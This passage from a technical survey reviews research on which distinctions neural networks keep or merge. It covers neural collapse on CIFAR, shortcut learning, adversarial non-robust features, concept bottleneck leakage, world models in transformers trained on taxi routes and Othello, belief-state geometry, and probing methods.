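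Kleinman and colleagues attribute the loss of information to how gradient descent behaves with small batches and large steps. But they also used weight decay in the photograph experiments, and it works faster under the same conditions. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 slows weight decay tenfold, and batches of 512 allow a quarter as many steps per epoch as batches of 128. The photograph experiments therefore do not separate the two explanations. Weight decay cannot be the whole cause, though, because the small checkerboard network discarded colour without it.

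CIFAR-100 was an exception. Its 100 classes are sorted into 20 groups of similar things, such as aquatic mammals. A ResNet-18 trained to name the group ended with a nearly minimal code, but information about the classes never visibly rose and fell. Kleinman and colleagues suggest that the training settings were unsuitable, that 500 images per class were too few, or that similar classes left little extra to learn. Training a network on the 100 classes for the first 20 epochs raised its final accuracy on the groups from 83.5% to 85.6%. Early training on a distinction that the final task didn't require helped here but hurt in the checkerboard task. One difference is that a photograph's class determines its group, whereas the checkerboard's colour alone gives no information about direction.

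### Ten classes inside five clusters

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, got what looks like the opposite result. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the same initial learning rate and weight decay, but they merged the classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. The last layer showed neural collapse, with the training photographs gathered into five tight clusters. But each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

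To find out how much class information remained, Yang and colleagues plotted each cluster in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points close together, and used a clustering algorithm to split it in two without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the last layer to predict the ten groups. On new photographs, it identified the ten original classes with more than 93% accuracy, nearly as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They matched groups to class names in whichever way scored best, but that choice could not produce such high accuracy by chance. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

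They also proved that gradient descent can create such excess distinctions in a simple network. The inputs come from four well-separated clouds of points, two for each label. At the start, each hidden unit happens to respond slightly more to some clouds than to others. Gradient descent strengthens a unit's response to a cloud roughly in proportion to the square of that response's current strength, so small initial differences grow. Many units come to respond strongly to one cloud and weakly to another with the same label. The output adds up the units, so it can be right for both clouds while the hidden layer separates them. The proof covers a limited period of training and a fixed readout, so it does not show that the separation lasts.

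In another experiment, Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. No property of a photograph predicts which of the two labels it received, so the true task partition still has only the ten original classes. Memorising all twenty labels still lowers the training loss, however. The network first moved towards ten clusters and later began to separate the twenty labels, though the ten-class structure remained visible at the end. The early code was therefore closer to the task partition than the final one.

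Similarity between classes affects which distinctions a network keeps. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the official CIFAR-100 groups, it mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both apart from buses and trains, and it mixed crabs with lobsters. Classes grouped at random separated much more clearly. This fits Kleinman and colleagues' suggestion about CIFAR-100, but it cannot explain the disagreement over CIFAR-10, where both teams grouped the classes arbitrarily.

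Differences in measurement may explain part of that disagreement. Suppose two clusters are 100 units apart, and each contains smaller clusters, one per original class, that are 1 unit apart with very little spread. The original class is fully recoverable, but a small decoder receives almost identical inputs for two classes in the same cluster and may not learn to separate them from limited data. Kleinman and colleagues' decoder had 7,500 training examples and several forms of regularisation, which discourage large weights or reliance on particular units. By contrast, t-SNE within a single cluster magnifies small differences. Kleinman and colleagues also scored the decoder by its log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, while Yang and colleagues counted correct answers.

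Differences in training may also explain some of the disagreement. Kleinman and colleagues put five classes in each group instead of two and lowered the learning rate on a different schedule. Yang and colleagues found the smaller clusters in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, another image classifier, and some combinations of learning rate and weight decay made the clusters clearer. Applying both measurements to the same trained network would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement. If Yang and colleagues' clusters appeared in a network with no usable class information, the excess distinctions would be present but too small for an ordinary decoder to find.

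More recent measurements also show that ordinary classifiers often keep irrelevant information. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained networks to name the shape of an object in artificial scenes. They estimated how much a layer reduced uncertainty about an irrelevant factor, beyond what certain labelled properties of the scene already revealed. The layer removed 42.7% of the uncertainty about orientation in one set of images, and 11.3% of the uncertainty about vertical position in another. The networks classified the shapes perfectly in both cases.

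### When more than one cue would do

In the experiments with merged classes, networks learned irrelevant distinctions in addition to the required ones. Networks can also learn one distinction in place of another. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this in *What shapes feature representations?*, using images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two kinds of image classifier to recognise one of these properties, then used linear probes to see which properties they could read from the upper layers.

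The probes worked well above chance even on untrained networks. Colour was the easiest property to read, followed by shape and then texture. Training on one property made it easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable, and made the others harder to read. However, the probes still identified the other properties more often than chance.

Hermann and Lampinen then made two properties predict the label equally well. If every triangle is red and every red object is a triangle, for example, a network can use either property. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was much easier to read than shape after training. When shape and texture both predicted it perfectly, shape was easier to read than texture. In both cases, the property that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read before training. The other property sometimes became harder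 to read than in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label correctly.

Neither choice is a merging error. Like smell and spots in the four training mushrooms, the two cues fit the task equally well until someone shows the network an input where they conflict, such as a blue triangle.

Another experiment did produce merging errors. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Sixteen of the digits encoded an easy cue, which a weighted sum can extract. The other sixteen encoded a hard cue, which depends on an exclusive-or, like the mushrooms that are poisonous when they have a smell or spots but not both. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy cue did. They measured a network's reliance on each cue by testing it on examples where the other cue was uninformative.

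When the easy cue was only weakly predictive, the networks relied on the hard one. But when the easy cue agreed with the label 80% of the time, they relied more on it, even though the hard cue was more accurate. Probes could recover the hard cue reliably only from networks that used it, and more powerful nonlinear probes did little better. Probes could often recover individual digits of the input, though, so the networks had kept some of the information from which a later layer could in principle compute the hard cue.

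A simple calculation shows what the networks had lost. If the two cues make mistakes independently and the labels are equally common, the probability of a positive label is:

| Easy cue (80% accurate) | Hard cue (90% accurate) | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.97 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.69 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.31 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.03 |

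All four probabilities differ, so a network must use both cues to minimise log loss. To minimise zero-one loss, it needs only the hard cue, which determines the more probable label in every row. A network that encodes only the easy cue minimises neither loss. But these networks had only 256 training examples and a limited number of training steps, so the failure shows what gradient descent finds from a small sample, not what a perfect minimiser would do.

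### Shortcuts

Researchers call such a substitute a shortcut if it works on the training data but fails in the situations people care about. Suppose a grower photographs every poisonous mushroom on a white plate and every harmless one on a wooden table. A network could then predict every label from the background, with no error under its objective. If only 80% of the poisonous mushrooms were on white plates, and another visible property predicted the label more reliably, a network that used only the plate would also fail by the standard of its own objective.

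*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that shortcuts in real photographs, like the easy cue in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, tend to predict the label less well than the intended features but to be more available to the network. The paper derives this pattern for linear networks, using a theory that describes training through a measure of similarity between inputs, and also finds it in a ResNet-18 trained on real images. In the linear networks, shortcut features still contributed more to the output than other features after training had converged.

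Which cues a network learns most easily depends on the images. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) cites earlier findings that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often rely on local texture, whereas people recognise objects mainly by shape. Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture in artificial images. Networks therefore have no fixed preference between the two, though they may still favour whichever cue is more accessible. The 2026 paper also finds that training with smaller batches reduces reliance on shortcuts. Small batches helped Kleinman and colleagues' networks to discard irrelevant classes too, but that is a different effect, because a shortcut predicts the training labels, whereas the extra class information in their networks was unnecessary.

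A network that learns a shortcut gains one distinction and loses another. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data to measure how much each layer contributed to errors on clean test images. No single layer was responsible. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers mostly by losing the intended feature. Retraining only the final readout might therefore fail to repair a network, because the layers below may have already lost the distinction it needs.

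### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many features people find meaningless are truly predictive, so not every such feature is a shortcut. Their evidence came from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to give the wrong answer. For instance, a slightly altered photograph of a dog may still look like a dog to people but lead a network to answer "cat".

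Ilyas and colleagues distinguished robust features, which still predict the label after small adversarial changes to an image, from non-robust features, which such changes can reverse. To test whether non-robust features are useful, they built training sets from adversarial examples. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog until an existing network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". To a person, these training sets are full of wrong labels. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that networks trained only on such images still classified new, unaltered photographs well. When Ilyas and colleagues instead removed non-robust features from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

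*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the mislabelled training set. In one, only the non-robust features predicted the new labels. In the other, the visible content also predicted them, but misleadingly, as if every dog were labelled "cat". A network that learned this visible rule would misclassify ordinary dogs. Networks trained on either set still generalised to ordinary photographs, so they must have learned something from the alterations that also holds in unaltered images.

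If these patterns change the probability of a label, they belong to the task partition. A network that ignored them to match human perception would make merging errors, which could explain the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. A network can therefore match its task without matching human categories, even if its features look like noise to people.

Later work narrows the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than predictive features, so fooling a network does not by itself show that it has learned a useful pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with patterns that people find meaningful, so they are less strange than the altered images suggest. It also allows that some non-robust features may be artefacts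 of the data set. Testing on more images from the same data set cannot distinguish such an artefact from a real property of cats, because both predict the label there.

### Forcing a network to use human concepts

Training a network directly on human categories can bring its features closer to those categories. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts the label from its concept scores. The model is trained to predict both the concepts and the label correctly. Users can inspect and correct the concept scores.

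The scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. For example, a model might score black wings at 0.91 for one black-winged species and 0.97 for another. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the difference between them identifies the species. Researchers call this concept leakage. Almudévar and colleagues trace it to the training objective, which requires each component to predict its concept but does not prevent it from encoding anything else.

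They found that concept labels can have little effect on how much information a network keeps about attributes the labels leave out. On CIFAR-10, they withheld some descriptive attributes of the photographs from the concept list. An ordinary network's representation removed 19.8% of the uncertainty about the withheld attributes, and a concept bottleneck model's removed 18.5%. On a set of bird photographs, both figures were 3.8%. The concept labels had a larger effect in the artificial scenes, where they lowered the figure for the irrelevant orientation from 42.7% to 20.6%.

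Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty on any information in a component beyond its own concept, and the orientation information fell to zero. In the photographs, the strongest penalty reduced the leaked information only modestly, to 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% for the birds. It also lowered accuracy in naming bird species from 77.6% to 73.5%. This drop in accuracy is unsurprising if the listed concepts omit something a model needs to identify a bird.

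Different measures of leakage can give very different verdicts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as any accuracy above the best that a predictor could achieve from the true concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a measure for each concept:

leakage = max( 0, [ I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y) ] / H(y) )

Here c is the concept's true value, ĉ is the model's prediction of it, y is the label and I is mutual information. The measure is positive when the predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, each trained once, and found average values of 0.052 for the standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based variant, which scores how well concepts and labels fit together. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicted the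 label from the image and not from its concepts, so the score shows only that its concept predictions carry little extra information about the label. Almudévar and colleagues measured what the representation contained and found that the same type of model kept more information about orientation (46.4%) than any other design they tested.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should not try to remove all leakage, meaning information from outside a model's list of concepts. If the list is incomplete, it merges inputs that the task requires the model to separate, and only leakage can separate them. The paper tests this on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with almost no leakage named the species with 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the 22 concepts about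 as well as the first model.

Users could still correct the model despite the additional units. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga had added a loss that penalized wrong labels when the model received the true concept values, which encouraged it to use those concepts. Correcting concepts then improved its accuracy. The five most heavily weighted inputs to each species' readout also overlapped almost completely with those of the model without leakage. Without this training, the overlap was much smaller. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when a model keeps the additional information separate from the part of the representation that a user edits.

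This is a good reply to the claim that leakage always makes corrections unreliable, but it doesn't show what information leaks. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the leaked information may include shortcuts and regards them as a general problem of neural networks. The 500 units have no names, so a user cannot tell whether the extra 26 percentage points come from a bird's unlisted markings or from the branches behind the bird.

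## Do sequence models group together histories that have the same future?

A sequence model receives a history, such as the moves of a game or the text so far, and predicts the next token. Its task partition therefore groups together histories that have the same future. Researchers define "the same future" exactly in two ways. Two histories are in the same Myhill–Nerode class when the same continuations are possible after both. They are in the same causal state when every continuation is also equally probable after both. Causal states are Shalizi and Crutchfield's partition applied to histories. They are at least as fine as Myhill–Nerode classes, and can be finer because two histories can allow the same continuations with different probabilities. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the same idea separately, by defining a state by what it predicts.

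Next-token probabilities alone are not enough to define these groups, because two histories can share them and still have different futures. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a source that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. If an observer starts reading at an unknown point and sees 01, the random digit must come next, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0. If the observer sees 10 instead, it is equally likely that the 1 was fixed and the pattern is about to restart with 0, or that the 1 was random and the fixed 1 comes next. In both cases, the next digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. But the digit after that is always 0 following 01, and is 1 three times out of four following 10.

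### Why next-token accuracy is weak evidence

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model has recovered all the rules of the sequence if it allows exactly the tokens that are possible after every history. But a model can be nearly right about the next token without having nearly recovered the rules. They illustrate this with a game called cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and four in a row has no effect. A move is legal unless its column is full, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

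A model that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of one seventh treats all histories as the same. Yet on a board with 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states. The states it merges differ only in which moves are legal far in the future. If one board has 10 discs in the first column and an otherwise identical board has 11, the shortest continuation that is legal on one board but not the other is 990 moves long.

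A network's architecture also affects how much of the state it has to hold. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and passes a single code forward. If it gives 01 and 10 the same code, later steps can't recover the difference, and the network will make avoidable errors on the second digit that follows. A transformer, the design behind most language models, computes activity at every position and uses attention to draw on activity at earlier positions. After 01, it could compute only the odds of the next digit, because a later position can still draw on the 0 and the 1. A transformer can therefore minimise its loss without holding the full state at any single position. Training may still favour a code that holds the full state, since the losses at later positions also adjust the weights that produce activity at earlier ones.

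### Testing whole continuations

Vafa and colleagues designed two tests that use whole continuations and require only a model's outputs. Their main example is a transformer that gives directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence lists an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "south-east". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

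The compression test takes two different routes of equal length that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route, using only turns to which the model gives a probability above 1%. The pair scores zero if any turn in those continuations gets a probability of 1% or less after the second route. Such a failure is the behavioural counterpart of an excess distinction, because the model treats two histories differently although they allow the same continuations.

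The distinction test uses routes to two different states. The researchers find the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second, so low recall corresponds to merging errors. To measure precision, the researchers take the continuations that the model accepts after the first route but rejects after the second, and calculate the share that are legal from the first state only.

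Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of taxi route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. They also tested two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
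| Taxi: shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi: noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello: synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi models chose a legal next turn almost every time, and the shortest-path model found the shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. The random-walk model scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared single turns, but 50% when they compared whole continuations.

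Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real street could explain a turn. The map still contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They drew a second map from correct routes in which they had changed turns at random, at the model's error rate. It was much closer to the real map, so the model's mistakes were not random.

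The same weakness appeared when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of the model's chosen turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns lowered the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% lowered it to 8%. The random-walk model still completed 74% of its routes when they replaced 75% of the turns. In Othello, replacing 1% of moves reduced the championship model's share of valid games to 66%, whereas the synthetic model stayed at 96% or above at every rate they tried.

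These scores measure agreement with the rules of the road or the game, which the training objective does not exactly reward. In the shortest-path data, a legal turn away from the destination never occurs, so its correct probability is zero. A perfect predictor of those data would reject most legal continuations and get low distinction scores. The same applies to legal Othello moves that no champion would play. This does not explain the shortest-path model's compression score of 0.10, because the shortest remaining route depends only on the taxi's location and destination. Compression scores are harder to interpret for the noisy routes, where the turns so far give evidence about the traffic. Two routes to the same state can therefore belong to different causal states, and the best predictions after them should differ.

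The compression test is also strict. If the failure rate were the same for every pair of routes and failures were independent, a model that failed on only 2.3% of continuations would fail at least once in 30 for about half the pairs. So the random-walk model's score of 0.50 is compatible with a network that usually treats the two histories in a pair alike.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar compression test on eight language models of the time, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues specified the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was 0.21. Scores across the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

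### Inside the taxi model

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity inside the random-walk model. For each intersection, they computed the average activity it produced in a layer, then identified the taxi's position by finding the nearest average. In the best layer, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections. The position code also affected the network's behaviour. When they replaced it with the code for another intersection, the network usually produced the turn that was correct from there.

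When the compression test was repeated on 146 pairs of routes, the model failed on 94 of them, but the position code gave the correct shared intersection after both routes in all 146. In the failed pairs, the network had therefore grouped the two histories correctly by position, but its outputs still differed later on.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to crowding. The network represents about 4,500 intersections as directions in its activity, and 90% of the variation among them lies in 244 of the 1,600 dimensions, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, a different intersection can become the most active, and the network may predict a turn that is legal only there. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides but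 5.4% in the rides used to draw the implied map. Moving the destination further away, with the two initial routes unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network's activity still indicated the right intersection after both routes in 99.8% of cases. Strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised the compression score on the original test from 0.52 to 0.69.

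So the map inside the network may be less distorted than the map in its outputs. Vafa and colleagues were right that the model treats equivalent histories differently, and the detour failures are real, but their tests could not show whether a distinction was missing or just unreliable. The internal map is also imperfect. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's code and gave the network a turn, the code of the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets.

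The training data also had a large effect on the networks' internal representations. In the shortest-path model, the same method identified only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. A linear probe that Vafa and colleagues trained on that model had identified the right intersection in 91% of test examples, but that share can be high even if many rarely visited intersections are hard to identify. Random walks reach intersections from many directions and continue in many different ways, so a network trained on them benefits more from learning that different routes lead to the same place.

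Changing the training objective may also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on the random walks for a transformer that also learns to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 0.523 to 0.556, when they compared two small models with the same training time. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that grouping histories that share a future slightly lowered distinction precision on the same benchmark.

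### Grouping by the next move

A network may group histories by which moves are legal next rather than by their full state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by retraining models on small new tasks. They gave each true state a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model on a few labelled histories and looked at its answers for others. A model that had learned the states should give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same Othello board, and often different answers for two that lead to different boards.

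Every model they tested chose legal Othello moves at least about 90% of the time, but most did poorly on this test. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored higher on both, at 0.71 and 0.84. In a simpler task, where an agent moved along a line of five positions, the recurrent models did better than the transformer. This might be expected if a transformer can reread its history instead of carrying the state forward.

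The models tended to give the same answers for different boards that had the same legal moves. Models that Vafa and colleagues retrained to draw the board also made many mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The models' grouping was thus closer to the partition for the next move than to the one for the whole future.

However, this does not show that the networks had merged those boards. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model had similar codes for intersections with the same legal turns, but the codes still differed enough to identify each intersection. A model with such codes would probably also give similar answers for similar states after a little retraining. Similar codes are also useful because a network that confuses two intersections with the same legal turns can still make a legal turn.

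Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but when they retrained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The test may explain part of this failure, because a planet's own mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit. Two planets of different mass can therefore have practically the same future positions and belong in the same cell of the prediction task, even though the forces on them differ.

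Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to how the original model received its inputs (*From Kepler to Newton*). The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and learned this only roughly. They used continuous coordinates in a simplified version of the task. A transformer given only the two latest positions encoded the force almost exactly (a linear probe had an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect). A transformer given 100 positions encoded the force less well (about 0.9), but it encoded the shape of the elliptical orbit almost exactly (0.998) and made better long-range predictions.

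In Liu and colleagues' simplified system, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, and vice versa. The two descriptions therefore divide histories into the same cells. By changing the context length, they changed how the code was arranged, and so which quantities were easy to read from it.

### Belief states

In Othello and the taxi data, a history determines the state exactly, but in many other tasks it gives only evidence about the state. Shai and colleagues studied such cases with hidden Markov processes, in which a source moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal observer who knows the process keeps a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Two histories that lead to the same belief state have the same probability distribution over future tokens.

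Their main example has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. For each token there is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits the token and moves to state j. For token A, the matrix T(A) is:

| | Moves to state 1 | Moves to state 2 | Moves to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source in state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| Source in state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
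| Source in state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

If η is the observer's current belief, written as a row of three probabilities, the belief after seeing A is ηT(A) divided by the sum of its entries. An observer with no information starts with η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives ηT(A) = (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). These numbers add up to 1/3, the probability of seeing A, and dividing by it gives a new belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, the matrix for B changes the belief to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Seeing B and then A would give (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the order of the tokens matters.

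Every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Each token maps the whole triangle into a smaller region near one corner. The latest token therefore determines which region the point is in, the token before it determines roughly where in that region, and so on. The points for all histories form a fractal, with smaller copies of the pattern inside larger ones.

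Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token from this source. They then examined its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers at each position to which every layer adds its results. They used linear regression to map these numbers to the observer's beliefs, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. The fractal also appeared for histories that they left out when fitting the map. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

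For this source, though, accurate next-token predictions already determine the belief. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first state, and similar equations hold for B and C. Any network that predicts well must therefore have the information, so the finding is about how easily the belief can be read from the network's activity.

A second, harder test uses a source that emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An observer who starts at an unknown point can have 36 different beliefs, many with the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and only weakly matched distances between next-token predictions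 (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that it needed only for later tokens, as the causal states require. It dropped some of them before the final layer, where they no longer affected the output.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these beliefs to make its predictions. The linear arrangement is not necessary for the three-digit task, since they cite a transformer by Rick Goldstein, with hand-chosen weights, that solves it perfectly without that arrangement. The regression is also much better at detecting when a network merges histories with different futures than when it separates histories with the same future. Histories with the same belief landed close together after the linear map, but the map discards most of the activity, and the discarded part could still record exactly which history occurred.

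*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how transformers produce this geometry and argues that attention changes the ideal updates. An ideal observer updates its beliefs one token at a time, whereas attention combines information from many earlier positions at once, so the intermediate geometry can differ from that of exact beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* extends the approach to interacting agents. It describes this approach, in which researchers specify the process and calculate the ideal beliefs, as complementary to inferring an unknown world model from behaviour.

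The findings of Shai and Vafa are compatible because they come from different tests. Shai and colleagues found an intricate and accurate map of the hidden states when they measured what a linear function could recover from the activity, averaged over histories. Vafa and colleagues found an incoherent map of Manhattan when they tested whether the outputs stayed consistent over long continuations, where one unlikely turn could count as a failure. Beckmann and colleagues found both results in the same taxi model, which had an accurate position code but failed the compression test.

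The data differed just as much. Shai's main source can produce only 59,049 strings of ten tokens, the longest that the network could read, so training could cover nearly all of them. The taxi problem has about 21 million combinations of intersection and destination, with many routes for each. Training could therefore give a network accurate states for Shai's source but leave a taxi network unreliable in rare situations.

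### Natural text

Ordinary language has no known list of causal states. Almost any change to a text changes the probability of some later text. If one recipe calls its main ingredient "mushrooms" and another calls it "fungi", both may continue with the same instructions, but each will tend to repeat its own word. Nearly every context therefore has its own causal state, and a network that matched these states exactly would merge almost no contexts.

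It is more useful to ask how much each merger raises the loss. As with the mushrooms, merging contexts with nearly equal predictions raises it very little, so these mergers do the least harm when a network has limited capacity. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language, the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could represent it only in compressed form.

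When the partition isn't known, researchers often compare language models with human categories. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models a description and asked for the matching word. "Earth's natural satellite" and a description of a glowing object in the night sky should both lead to "moon", so the task tests whether models give the same answer to differently worded histories that share a next word. LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave the exact word for 79.5% of descriptions after one example of the task and for 89.5% after 24 examples.

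Xu and colleagues then compared the model's activity for thousands of concepts. Once the prompt contained about 24 examples, the pattern of similarities between concepts was nearly the same whichever examples were used. Other models that did well on the task had similar patterns. The similarities also agreed with people's ratings of word pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives every word one fixed code. When people had to choose the odd one out of three pictured objects, the model's similarities predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. People's choices can reflect what objects look and feel like, which a model trained on text learns only indirectly.

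In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found a weaker match within categories. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, such as birds and furniture, and grouped the items by their codes in more than 40 language models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' groups matched the human categories at about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT-large, a model with 340 million parameters (adjustable weights) that learns by filling in missing words, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger.

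People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. For example, a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's code was to the code for its category name. In most models, the correlation between this similarity and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. The difference from Xu's result may arise partly because, for typicality, Shani and colleagues mainly used the fixed code that a model assigns to a word before any context, while Xu and colleagues used activity computed from a whole description.

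Both comparisons can show whether items that people group together also have similar codes, but neither directly measures merging errors or excess distinctions. People put robins and penguins in the same category, for example, but a text about one continues differently from a text about the other, so a language model has to tell them apart.

Shani and colleagues argue that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do, at the cost of nuance. They scored each grouping by the number of bits needed to identify an item's group plus the spread of the models' codes within groups, and the models' groups scored better than the human categories. But they formed the models' groups with k-means, an algorithm that looks for groups with as little spread as possible. Human categories weren't chosen to reduce that spread, so the models' groups would probably score better even if the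 models kept every nuance that people do.

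## How can one tell that a feature found inside a network is one it uses?

Most of the evidence about language models came from probes and similarity scores. These can find properties inside a model, but only an intervention can show whether the output depends on them.

### Encoded but not needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. They kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help to separate the three answers. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 82.9% of the time for a network trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense.

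Much of the information about tense came from the networks' starting word codes, which were learned in earlier training on other text. With random starting codes, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task, in which networks were trained to detect whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. The "c" is an excess distinction, which a network with spare capacity seems to keep by accident.

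In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) added an intervention in their study of the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from the last layer, then deleted the direction the probe used. They repeated this on what remained until no linear probe did better than always giving the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94%, because in this test its input included the word it had to predict.

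| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

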